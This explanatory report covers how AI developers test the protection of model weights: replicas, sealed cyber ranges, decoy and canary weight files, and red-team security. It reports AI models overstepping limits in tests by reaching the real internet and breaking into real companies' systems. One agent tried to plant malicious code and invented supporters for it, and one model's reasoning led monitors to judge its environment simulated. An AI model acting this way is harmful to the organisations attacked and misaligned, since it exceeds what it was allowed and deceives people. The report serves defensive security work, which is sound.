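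Anthropic's 2025 document covers a wider range of attackers in much less detail. The company used red-team exercises to find weaknesses its planners had overlooked, and it employs outside testers to simulate attacks on its infrastructure and products. It also plants honeypots, false targets that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The document doesn't give the results of the exercises. It also doesn't list what was off limits to the testers, so a reader can't tell whether they were allowed to attack the management software or copy anything out.

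Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret. A thief who knew the bandwidth limit could copy slowly enough to stay under it, and a list of untested servers would show them where to start. But developers could disclose, without helping a thief much, whether their testers sent a full-size file outside and whether their defenders stopped a real job.

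## Testing on a replica instead of the live system

An operator can let testers corrupt a checkpoint on a replica, a separate copy or model of the real system built for testing, even if it would never allow this on a live training cluster. The testers can wreck the replica, restore it overnight and attack it again. But a replica always differs from the real cluster, and some of the differences are in the parts a thief could exploit most easily.

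### Four kinds of replica

A cyber range is a facility that hosts replicas, usually as networks of virtual machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to measure how well AI models can hack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models attacked two ranges over 122 runs. Such an exercise requires replicas because nobody could return a live network to the same state after each of 122 attacks.

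A cyber range seldom contains much AI hardware. For a closer match, engineers can use the real cluster's configuration files to build a smaller one with, say, 64 chips. The smaller cluster runs the same management software with the same permissions, so it will reproduce any mistake in those permissions, but not problems that depend on the real cluster's size.

Operators can also use a spare section of the real cluster as a replica, such as machines set aside for firmware attacks. These machines have the same kinds of chips and network cards as the live system, but malicious firmware can survive an ordinary wipe, so engineers may have to scrap some parts afterwards.

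A software model represents the cluster without running a working copy of it. It may be a list of machines, accounts and permissions that a program searches for routes to the weights. More elaborate models imitate physical equipment. A town is unlikely to allow test cyberattacks on its water treatment plant, but Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the company's Claude model to emulate such attacks on a detailed simulation of a plant.

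| Replica | What testers can do that a live test usually forbids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | Delete logs, crash servers, repeat an attack many times | Little or no real AI hardware |
| Scaled-down cluster | Take over the management software, corrupt checkpoints | Misses problems of size and age |
| Spare section | Attack firmware and network switches | Hard to disconnect completely |
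| Software model | Search every recorded route to the weights | Contains only what someone entered |

Repeating an attack on a replica helps testers find weaknesses that a single run would probably miss. An attack that works one time in five has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs. Repetition also lets testers compare defences. If 20 of 50 attacks succeed against the current alarm settings and only 10 of 50 against new ones, the new settings are probably better. Human testers learn from each run, which biases the comparison unless they alternate between the two settings. AI agents can avoid this problem by starting every run with the same knowledge.

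Destructive tests need a record that the attackers can't reach. MITRE's *AE Operation Build Guidance* (2022), a guide to building decoy environments for watching intruders, recommends collecting the data on a separate system.

### What a copy leaves out

Engineers build a replica from what they know about the real system, so it lacks anything they have forgotten, such as a model checkpoint that a researcher copied to a shared drive or the account of a contractor who left two years ago. An attacker on the live network might find either within a week.

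Configuration drift, the gradual change in a system as people adjust it by hand, causes a similar error. Suppose an engineer opens a network connection to rescue a training run and forgets to close it. The configuration file still lists the connection as closed, so a replica built from that file will be safer than the live cluster.

Defenders on a range usually know they are in an exercise and have no other work to do. They also face much less background noise. Suppose the live cluster sets off 2,000 alarms a day, and the staff have time to investigate 200 of them. If an attack sets off five ordinary-looking alarms and the staff choose at random, they have about a 41 percent chance of investigating at least one. On a quiet replica with ten alarms a day, they would investigate all five.

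Links to suppliers are also hard to copy. A live cluster receives software packages, repairs and remote support from outside, while a replica usually has simplified versions of these or none. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got online through the service that supplied software packages. A replica without that service would not have had this route.

All these omissions make the defences look better than they are. A replica can also make them look worse, for instance if it lacks security staff or a monitoring tool that the real cluster has. The organisers therefore can't correct for a poor replica by assuming the real cluster is always a little weaker.

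### Checking the replica against the original

A team that didn't build the replica should compare it with the live system before the attack, using methods that only read data or do something harmless:

1. Scan the live network for machines, accounts, connections and very large files. Compare the results with the replica, not with the company's records, which may have the same gaps.
2. Compare the settings that are actually in force on both systems, including firmware versions and permissions.
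3. Carry out about 20 harmless actions on both, such as a failed login or a large transfer of worthless data. Note which ones set off an alarm and how long each alarm takes.
4. Take the routes that testers found in the last live test and see whether they would have existed on the replica before the company repaired them.
5. For every difference, decide whether it could affect a route to the weights. Correct it if so, or record that part of the system as untested.

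The first two steps should cover every machine. Checking 300 machines at random and finding no differences would be good evidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the machines differ. But if one forgotten server in a cluster of 10,000 machines holds an old checkpoint, the sample has only a 3 percent chance of including it.

The comparison also goes out of date. If 1 percent of machines change each day in some way that matters, about a quarter will have changed after a month. The team should repeat the scan just before the exercise and put the scan's date in the report.

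### Which questions belong on which system

Testers should use a replica to find out what an attack does to a machine, and the live system to find out what is really there and how people respond. They can split a question that involves both.

| Question | Where to test it |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker take over a server through its firmware? | Spare section |
| Which of two alarm settings stops more attacks? | Range or scaled-down cluster |
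| Are there forgotten copies of the weights? | Live system |
| Will the night shift notice a slow transfer? | Live system, with worthless data |
| Can an attacker destroy the backups? | Replica for the method; live system for who has permission |

When an attack succeeds on the replica, an engineer can check whether the live system has the same software version and settings. This may take only a few minutes and doesn't require attacking the live system. It is harder to draw conclusions from a failed attack, because the live system may have an attack route that the replica lacks.

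Results from the replica can also fill gaps in a live test. Suppose testers try a firmware attack ten times on spare racks, and it succeeds seven times, after about six hours' work. When the red team reaches the same point on the live cluster, the control team can make it wait six hours and then grant access with 70 percent probability. This resembles the delay that a controller imposes at a door in a nuclear exercise, and the estimates need the same care. Seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 35 to 93 percent, so more runs would be worthwhile if the result of the test depends on this step.

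### The reported test of Mythos on classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed official confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, but said this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

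Kiteworks, a company that sells data-security products, says in *When AI Becomes the Red Team* that Mythos attacked a replica of NSA systems, alongside other tools and with engineers present. It attributes this to a later clarification by a journalist who had published Rudd's remark. Finley's report doesn't mention a replica. The claim is plausible, since the NSA would have good reason to keep an AI hacker off its working networks. But neither the NSA nor Anthropic has confirmed it, and a replica of one agency's systems doesn't fit easily with Warner's "almost all of our classified systems".

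If the NSA did use a replica, the vulnerabilities probably exist on the real network wherever the replica copied its software and settings accurately, and the agency could check each one. Outsiders can learn much less from the speed, because neither account gives the access Mythos started with, how closely the replica matched the original, or whether anyone was defending it. A foreign attacker would first have to get into a classified network and then avoid its security staff, which could take far longer than finding the flaws. The exercise is good evidence that Mythos can find weaknesses quickly in systems of this kind, but not that anyone could take over the NSA's real network in hours.

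### Ranges that turned out to be connected

A range is only safe for destructive attacks if it is cut off from everything else. In several AI tests in 2026, it wasn't.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the real internet and broke into the systems of three organisations in all. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

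Anthropic's first search of its records missed some of the runs with internet access. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that it had found only in August.

The same fault affected other developers. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability at another company after Irregular's error gave it internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real. A source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards.

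An agent that gets online during a test has not necessarily escaped, because the testers may have left the connection open by mistake or on purpose. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's July case, in which an AI agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to get online. At AISI, the testers deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

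In July, Anthropic considered its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet; one decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet.

Anthropic then recreated one incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. But the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

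### How to seal a range and check the seal

Uneventful practice runs are weak evidence that a range is closed. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. At a rate of one in 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that a thousand practice runs would produce no incident.

Engineers should test the connections directly by trying to reach an outside server that they control. They can try web traffic, DNS requests, the package service and any other route they can think of. They should run these tests from every machine in the range, and must include the machines that the attackers are supposed to break into. In Anthropic's first three cases, the open connection was on machines that Claude reached as part of the test.

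In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the AI model.

An attacker who finds an unknown flaw can escape even a correctly configured range, so the range needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. Anthropic asks partners to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside another sealed environment. The evaluation organisation METR warns users of its testing software that separate test environments can share a physical machine, and offers hardened versions with an extra boundary around each environment. A range for testing weight protection should share no machines with the real cluster, so that a tester who breaks out isn't already inside the cluster that holds the weights.

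Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it would be less realistic. That is a fair point, but organisers can often copy the necessary tools and websites into the range. If they can't, they can allow only particular sites, as METR does in its strict setting. Even this carries some risk, since AISI's agent tried to plant its code through GitHub, which many organisers would readily allow. A read-only copy of the site would be safer.

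Anthropic now wants the model's instructions to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no internet access. A model that believes it has no access has a reason to think any real website it finds is fake. Organisers should also confirm that the task has a permitted solution, because some of AISI's agents wrongly believed that theirs didn't. Irregular recommends rechecking fictional names before each run in case someone has registered a matching website. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because internet standards reserve the ending, so nobody can register one.

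Finally, someone has to watch the range while the test is running. At AISI, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring of outgoing data. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Irregular points out that misconduct is hard to spot in the logs of a hacking exercise because nearly everything in them looks suspicious. Reading an AI attacker's reasoning may not help either. When Anthropic tried new monitors that did this on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led the monitors to classify the environment as simulated. Outgoing traffic is a much simpler signal, because a single successful connection out of a supposedly sealed range is enough reason to stop the test.

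## Building decoy and canary weights as targets

Decoy weights give testers a worthless file to steal from the real systems. The exercise can then show whether the night shift on a live cluster would notice someone copying a model out, which a test on a replica can't do. The testers find the file, get the key that opens it, copy it and send the whole copy to a server outside the company. The control team then calculates a checksum, a short code that depends on every byte of a file, for the original and the stolen copy. If the two match, the theft worked, and nobody has to argue about whether the testers could have managed the last step.

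No published exercise seems to have used decoy weights this way. The closest research covers decoy documents, passwords and machines. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy server that appears to run an AI model but has none. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews traps for people who copy a model by asking it many questions. Neither covers the theft of a weight file, so any design for decoy weights relies on inference from related evidence, and a developer should test it on a small scale first.

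### Targets, alarms and marks

Decoy weights are a target, so a fair test gives them the same protection as real weights and no more. Canary weights are an extra defence. No honest employee has a reason to open them, so any attempt to read them sets off an alarm. A watermark is a pattern in the weights that shows where a copy came from, and it helps only if someone later finds the stolen copy.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes the closest published equivalent to canary weights. It explains how to add an alarm to model files in Pickle, a format that can run code when a program loads the file. The added code looks up a unique internet address, which alerts the owner, and the model otherwise works as before. A thief can avoid the alarm by loading the file offline. The alarm also won't work in safer formats that can't run code, such as safetensors,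 which NVIDIA prefers.

With those formats, the alarm has to come from the storage system, which can report every attempt to read the file. But a backup program may read every file each night, and if those reads set off the alarm, staff will soon ignore it. If engineers exempt the backup program, a thief who steals its password can copy the canary without setting off the alarm. Exempting only reads at the usual hour from the usual machine would leave a smaller gap.

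Attaching an alarm like this to the target would spoil a test, because defenders would catch thefts of the decoy that they would miss if the real file were stolen. The control team can still log every read of the decoy, as long as no one else sees the log. Any canaries the company already has elsewhere on the cluster are part of its defences and should stay on.

Watermarks are much better developed. Engineers were hiding them in neural networks before large language models existed, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). Recent schemes mark each copy differently. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes one for models that use only a few of their many parts, called experts, to process each piece of text. A secret phrase makes a marked model choose unusual experts, and the pattern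 of choices encodes who received that copy. In tests on five models, the method identified the recipient up to 100 percent of the time from the weights and at least 98.8 percent from the model's output alone.

A thief with two differently marked copies could average them to blur both marks. The codes that Liu and colleagues use resist this up to a chosen number of copies, and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to make such averaging harder. Liu and colleagues assume the thief can't afford large-scale retraining, but a foreign state might be able to.

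A developer could use such marks to tell its own copies apart. If the backup, the evaluation machines and the customer servers each held a differently marked copy, the mark in a leaked model would show which of them to investigate. A test can do this more easily if the decoy contains random numbers, because the control team can generate each copy from a different secret starting number, called a seed. A few hundred numbers from a stolen fragment would be enough to identify the copy, even if the testers had rounded them to make the file smaller.

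### How attackers behave around decoys

In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009) built files that looked like tax forms, receipts and password lists. The files contained working logins that the researchers monitored. To find attackers, they set up computers with three fictitious users, filled the users' folders with genuine old files and a few decoys, and posted the login details in online forums.

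Twenty people logged in during the first week. Five set off an alarm, mostly by trying the email passwords in a decoy, and intruders tried at least twice to copy decoys to another machine. Nobody knows how many of the other 15 were thieves who avoided the bait and how many were just curious, so the trial can't give a detection rate. It does show that some intruders will open, copy and use a decoy, although a file called "stolen passwords" is more tempting than most.

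The researchers also tried documents that contacted a server when someone opened them. Their PDF version worked in all 11 tests with Adobe's reader and in neither of the two tests with other readers. NVIDIA's canary has the same weakness, since both alarms depend on which software the thief uses.

*The Tularosa Study* (2019) describes the design of a much larger experiment with professionals, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 red teamers. Each spent a day attacking their own copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but resisted every attack. The researchers told some people in each group that there might be deception on the network.

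| Measure | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 63 | 60 |
| People who copied valuable files out | 13 | 6 |
| Average number of successful attacks each person reported | 6.5 | 1.4 |

The gap in copied files just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but several other measures also favoured the defenders. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. But an ordinary network scan would have set one off, because half the machines were decoys and a single packet of data was enough to trigger the mildest alarm. By contrast, one decoy weight file among thousands of real files might go untouched for months.

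Only one person correctly identified any of the decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. But the participants had one day, and more than half of them said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer. They also faced no active defenders and no risk of prison.

The effect of the warning matters more for a test of weight protection. Among people who faced decoys, those told about possible deception set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. One participant admitted wasting a lot of time looking for the deception. Red teamers who know that a training cluster contains a decoy might do the same. The test would then measure their skill at spotting fakes, so it would be better to tell them exactly which file to take.

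AI agents can be even more suspicious. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 attacks by seven AI models on a cloud system. In one experiment, the company planted a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. Four of the models reached at least one target in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some gave up early, leaving targets they could have broken into. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in these results. It acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive.

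A control team that uses AI agents as testers should therefore read the agents' logs after a failed attack. If an agent reached the decoy but left it alone because it suspected a trap, the defences shouldn't be credited with preventing the theft.

### Four ways to fill the file

The simplest decoy is a file of random numbers, but an attacker could use compression to tell completely random bits from real weights. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, eight of which record its rough size. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the seven most common of the 256 possible sizes account for over 95 percent of the weights in leading open models, so software can shrink the files by about a third without losing any data. The same software can't shrink a file of completely random bits.

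Thieves may compress a model before copying it, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. A real 2-terabyte file would shrink to about 1.3 terabytes and take 15 days to copy at 1 megabyte a second. A decoy of the same size made of random bits would take 23 days because random bits don't compress, giving defenders eight extra days to notice. Engineers can avoid this by drawing the decoy's weights from a bell curve. According to *LCT* (2026), the part of each weight that records its size then carries 2.545 bits of information, compared with 2.58 to 2.70 bits in a real model, so the decoy and the real model compress almost equally well.

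Bell-curve numbers still won't fool a thief who examines them closely, because training leaves patterns in a model's matrices, the large grids of numbers that make it up. These patterns show up in a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. A random matrix has a smooth, predictable set of these values. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared over 110 pairs of models and could distinguish independently trained ones by their singular values. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method that doesn't require running the model, so a thief could check one matrix before copying the rest.

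An openly released model would pass that check, because it is a real model. Engineers can rename it, change its format and add small random differences so that its checksum no longer matches the public version's. A well-prepared thief could still recognise it. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) found that the spread of the weights in certain layers stays distinctive even after a lot of further training, and used this to link a Huawei model to Alibaba's Qwen. The decoy may also be too small if the company's own model is larger than any open one. Engineers could enlarge a mixture-of-experts model by adding experts that it never uses.

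An obsolete internal model is the most convincing decoy, but it is usually the worst choice because a thief could learn from it how the company builds its models, and it may still be capable enough to misuse. A simple rule is to use an old model only if the company would be willing to publish it.

The last candidate is an encrypted blank, a file of zeros encrypted in the same way as the company's real weights. Anyone without the key sees random-looking data in both files and can't tell them apart, but testers who get the key find only zeros. A blank is therefore useful for testing whether defenders notice a transfer, but not much that happens after the testers open the file.

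| Contents | Believability | Harmlessness | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve random numbers | Good at a glance, poor under analysis | Very good, if the layer sizes are false | Very good: a separate seed for each copy |
| Repackaged open model | Good, unless the thief compares it with public models | Very good | Good, with a watermark in each copy |
| Obsolete internal model | Very good | Poor | Good, with a watermark in each copy |
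| Encrypted blank | Very good without the key, none with it | Very good | Good for exact copies; poor after decryption |

For most tests, the best decoy is probably a repackaged open model, encrypted like the real weights. It compresses like real weights, it runs, and its theft would do no harm. If nobody needs to run the model, random numbers drawn from a bell curve are a reasonable substitute. In both cases, engineers shouldn't copy the list of layer names and sizes from the company's newest model, because a thief could learn from it how that model is built.

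### Giving the decoy the same protection

If the decoy is easier to steal than the real weights, a successful theft proves little. The control team can compare the two files feature by feature:

| Feature | What the decoy needs | What a mismatch would do |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The same total, split into the same number of pieces | A small file could slip under the limits on outgoing data |
| Format and names | The company's usual format and naming style | Monitoring tools might not recognise the file as weights |
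| Storage | The same servers and backup schedule | The test would measure some other server's defences |
| Keys | A separate key, kept in the same system with the same approvals | Testers could skip the hardest step |
| Permissions | The same people and programs with access | More accounts would mean more ways in |
| Monitoring | The same alarms, set to the same levels | Extra alarms would flatter the defenders |

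Two of these requirements put the real weights at risk. If one key opens both files, or one permission covers both, testers who gain access to the decoy also gain access to the real weights. The decoy therefore needs its own key, which opens nothing else, and its own permission group with the same members and rules as the real one. No password, link or saved login stored with the decoy should lead to the real weights.

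This separation makes the test slightly artificial. Suppose testers get into the decoy's permission group through a forgotten service account that an administrator once added to it. An engineer must then check whether the real group contains the same account. If it does, the finding applies to the real weights. Otherwise, someone made a mistake when copying the group, and the testers should look for another route.

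The defenders must believe that the decoy file is real and valuable. Security teams often keep a list of the data that matters most, and they may respond slowly to the theft of a file that isn't on it. A storage engineer on the control team can add the decoy to this list and save the file through the same process as any other checkpoint, preferably months before the attack. A 2-terabyte file that someone adds by hand the week before a test, with no training records or earlier versions, will look odd to anyone who checks.

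Bowen and colleagues also warn that decoys can interfere with honest users. A researcher who mistook the decoy for a real checkpoint could waste days on it, and someone might release it to customers. The control team can reduce the risk by choosing a project name that no active team uses and quietly blocking any attempt to deploy the file.

The record of which file is the decoy needs protection too. For passwords, *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes storing 19 false ones beside each user's real one, so that a thief who steals the whole list won't know which to try. Only a separate, well-protected computer called a honeychecker stores the position of the real password, and it raises an alarm when someone tries a false one. The control team should likewise keep the list of decoys and their seeds off the cluster, in a place where neither the testers nor the defenders can find it.

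The company could use the rest of the scheme as a permanent defence by storing 19 canary files beside its real weights. A thief choosing at random would have a 5 percent chance of picking the real file, and copying all 20 would be impractical if each took 23 days. The canaries would take up 38 terabytes, a small amount for a large cluster.

### Checking whether anyone can tell

The 5 percent figure holds only if the false files look as real as the true one. Juels and Rivest stated this assumption, and five years later *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 104 million leaked passwords. With one guess, a basic attacker found the real password 29 to 33 percent of the time. An attacker who knew personal details, such as the user's name and birthday, found it 57 to 68 percent of the time. People put such details in their passwords, but the methods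 for making false ones didn't account for this.

An insider at an AI developer has a similar advantage. Researchers know which projects exist and who works on them, so they could recognize a plausible but invented project name that a stranger might accept.

Imperfect decoys are also a bigger problem for weights than for passwords. A weight thief needs to choose correctly only once, while a criminal with a stolen password list usually wants to get into many accounts. Even if each login attempt had only a 25 percent chance of setting off an alarm, ten attempts would set off at least one about 94 percent of the time.

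Bowen and colleagues define a test of believability in which a judge sees one decoy and one real document and tries to pick the real one. If the decoy is perfect, the judge will be right half the time. For weights, the control team could prepare 20 pairs, each with a piece of a real weight file and a piece of a decoy, along with the files' names, dates and permissions. The judges should be engineers who already have access to real weights and won't take part in the exercise, and they should work on a machine inside the protected area.

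If the judges can only guess, the chance that they get 15 or more of the 20 right is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 2%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 pairs right, and 2²⁰ is the number of possible sets of answers. A score of 15 is therefore good evidence that the judges can see a difference. The control team should ask what gave the decoy away, fix it and repeat the test with new judges.

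A score of 10 out of 20 is weak evidence that the judges were guessing, even though guessing would produce that score on average. With so few pairs, their true success rate could still be as high as about 73 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). Judges with a true rate of 65 percent would score below 15 about three times in four. With 100 pairs and 50 correct answers, the upper limit falls to about 60 percent.

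These calculations also assume that each answer is independent. A judge who notices that every decoy has the same creation date will get all 20 right, and one who misses it may get only ten. Having 20 judges look at one pair each is therefore better than having one judge look at 20 pairs. The control team should also give a few of the judges compression software, a set of public models for comparison and plenty of time, because a well-equipped thief would have all three.

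How believable a decoy must be depends on whom it has to fool. In a test it has to fool the defenders, even if the testers know it is a decoy, because defenders may not bother to chase a thief who is taking a file they know is worthless. Canary weights have to fool the thief, though perhaps only briefly. Bowen and colleagues point out that opening a file to see whether it is real may be enough to trigger the alarm.

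### How a decoy can mislead

The most likely mistake is to store the decoy somewhere less secure than the real weights. An operator who is nervous about the main storage servers may offer an old server instead. If the testers succeed there, the company will look more vulnerable than it is, though it could look safer than it is if the old server happens to be isolated. Before the attack, an engineer can list every account and machine that can reach each file. If 60 accounts can open the decoy and 25 can open the real weights, the decoy isn't ready to be used in the test.

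Using a new file in a new location for each test keeps defenders from tuning their alarms to the decoy, but even a new decoy can stand out if nobody uses it. Evaluation jobs might read a real checkpoint 200 times a day, and a thief's copy would be one more read among them. Software that looks for unusual activity is much more likely to flag the same read on a file that nobody has touched for a month, which will make the defences look better than they are.

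The remedy is to have ordinary jobs read the decoy about as often as they read similar files. This is another reason to prefer an open model, since its test scores will look normal. A model made of random numbers will produce gibberish, which may lead a researcher to ask questions. If the real target is a backup that people rarely open, jobs should read the decoy just as rarely.

A decoy in storage doesn't test how well the weights are protected in the memory of machines running the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers attackers who bypass the storage system by hiding stolen weights in a server's normal replies to users. The control team could test part of this risk by running the open-model decoy on a few spare servers with the usual protections and letting the testers attack those servers.

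### Which cluster limits a decoy removes

| Limit on a live cluster | Effect of a decoy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No copying out | Mostly removes it | Testers can send a full-size file outside |
| No targeting of researchers | Reduces it | Staff can approve real access to a worthless file |
| Fixed windows | Reduces it | The decoy can stay in place all year for short attacks on random days |
| No contact with the running job | Reduces it slightly | Testers can attack a small job that uses the decoy |
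| No attacks on suppliers | Reduces it slightly | Testers can safely try to read discarded drives that held the decoy |
| No attacks on management software, firmware or network fabric | Leaves it | An attack can disrupt the cluster whatever file the testers want |
| No halting | Leaves it | Stopping the real run costs just as much |

A decoy can make the ban on halting harder to enforce, because defenders who think someone is stealing the company's best model may stop the real training run before the control team can intervene. The control team should either set aside money to cover a halt or arrange for a trusted manager to intercept the order to stop.

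## Preventing the test itself from exposing the weights

A red team that gets close to the weights gives real thieves new ways to steal them. They could steal a tester's login, use a program the testers left behind, or read the report explaining how the testers got in. A company can't take back a copied weight file, so it has to plan for these risks before the test starts.

### How a test can help a thief

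In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its red team used on customers. According to FireEye (2020), the tools ranged from simple scripts for studying a network to complete attack frameworks. None used a zero-day, and many were already public. FireEye hadn't yet seen anyone use the stolen tools, but it published hundreds of countermeasures so that others could detect them. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) also reported no misuse, but warned that intruders could use the tools to take control of systems.

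The theft of FireEye's tools could have been worse. Schneier (2020), in *FireEye Hacked*, quotes a news report that compares it with an earlier theft of NSA hacking tools, which North Korea and Russia used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion. The NSA had designed its own tools, while FireEye had mostly based its tools on malware it had seen in other attacks. A red team that spends three months writing software to beat one cluster's defences produces something closer to the NSA's tools, at least for that cluster.

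Attackers can also download testing tools legally. Techzine's *Pentesting tool exploited in large-scale attacks* describes attackers using TeamFiltration, a program written for legitimate testing, against cloud accounts at about 100 organisations. Guarding a tool that anyone can download achieves little, so a developer should concentrate on protecting software that testers write or adapt for its systems.

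Thieves also have reason to target evaluators such as METR, which get special access to models from AI developers. METR (2026) describes two attacks it faced. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, where a flaw in an app had switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of free credits. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems with AI agents and tried to phish its staff. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, although a bug had left some output from restricted models accessible to outsiders.

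Testers can also leave behind a way in. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test of an unnamed infrastructure organisation. The red team's phishing emails failed, but the team then found a web shell on a public server and used it to run commands there. The organisation's defenders hadn't known about it. The report's summary attributes the web shell to another firm's earlier security assessment, but the detailed account says it was probably left over from a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws. About two weeks after getting in, CISA's testers controlled the server that manages logins for the Windows network.

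The test report is also valuable to a thief because it describes the target's weaknesses. A breach at the security firm BePrime reportedly exposed such reports on its clients, according to BeyondMachines' *BePrime cybersecurity breach exposes client pentest reports and network infrastructure*. The intruder apparently got in through administrator accounts that didn't require a second proof of identity.

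Even a harmless test can cause trouble if people who weren't told about it find it. In August 2018 two outside companies warned the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) about a website that imitated the login page of its national voter database. The DNC contacted federal law enforcement, then learned that a contractor for the Michigan Democrats had built the site to test the party's security (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*). The DNC's security chief called it "an unauthorized test, not an attack". The site hadn't yet collected any passwords, but if the test had gone ahead, the contractor could have obtained real ones without the DNC's knowledge.

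The opposite mistake, dismissing a real theft as part of a test, is more dangerous for model weights. METR overlooked the theft of its key partly because its own evaluations use a lot of computing and often produce odd errors. A developer whose testers send out a worthless file every day could similarly overlook a real theft. Checking each alarm against the testers' log prevents both mistakes, but only if someone who sees the alarm knows the log exists, and nobody at the DNC did.

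Organisers sometimes relax the defences as well. In CISA's three-month test, the defenders spent several weeks cutting off the testers, until the testers had programs running on only four machines. The organisers then told the defenders to report what they saw but stop blocking it. That order might have made it easier for a real intruder to get in by the same route.

Finally, a tester could be dishonest or under pressure from someone else. That tester would be an insider threat whose suspicious behavior could easily be explained as part of the test.

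### Before the attack

The first safeguard is to vet the testers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) calls for a red team of at least three people. The leader needs five years' experience and the others two, and their firm must supply at least five references. The firm also checks everyone's background, including specialists who help only briefly, and the client must agree to any change of personnel. Background checks will catch some unsuitable people but may miss others, so the later safeguards should assume that any single tester might be dishonest.

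The contract then has to protect what the testers learn. TIBER-EU requires the testers' security to be at least as strict as the client's. The ECB's model contract requires the testing firm to limit information about the test to people who need it, log all access to it and report any security incident immediately, and it allows the client to send in an auditor to check. Under the ECB's guidance on control teams, someone hired from outside to lead the team needs similar treatment, including vetting and a ban on keeping sensitive data afterwards.

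A bank can probably find testers whose security matches its own, but an AI developer trying to keep out a foreign intelligence service may not, because few consulting firms have defences of that kind. The developer could have testers work in its own building, on computers it supplies, and leave their notes there. These precautions would also help if it followed the ECB's strong recommendation to hire a different firm for every test, which keeps the attacks varied but increases the number of firms that have studied its weaknesses.

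### During the attack

Testers should have access only while they need it. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance each week of stealing a tester's login. The chance of theft is about 11 percent if the login works for all 12 weeks of a test, but about 2 percent if it works only for the two weeks when the tester needs it. If the control team forgets to disable the login for a year after the test, the chance rises to 47 percent. After its two incidents, METR shortened the life of its credentials and reduced the permissions of some of them. The theft of the key would have been much more serious if the key had given access to unreleased models.

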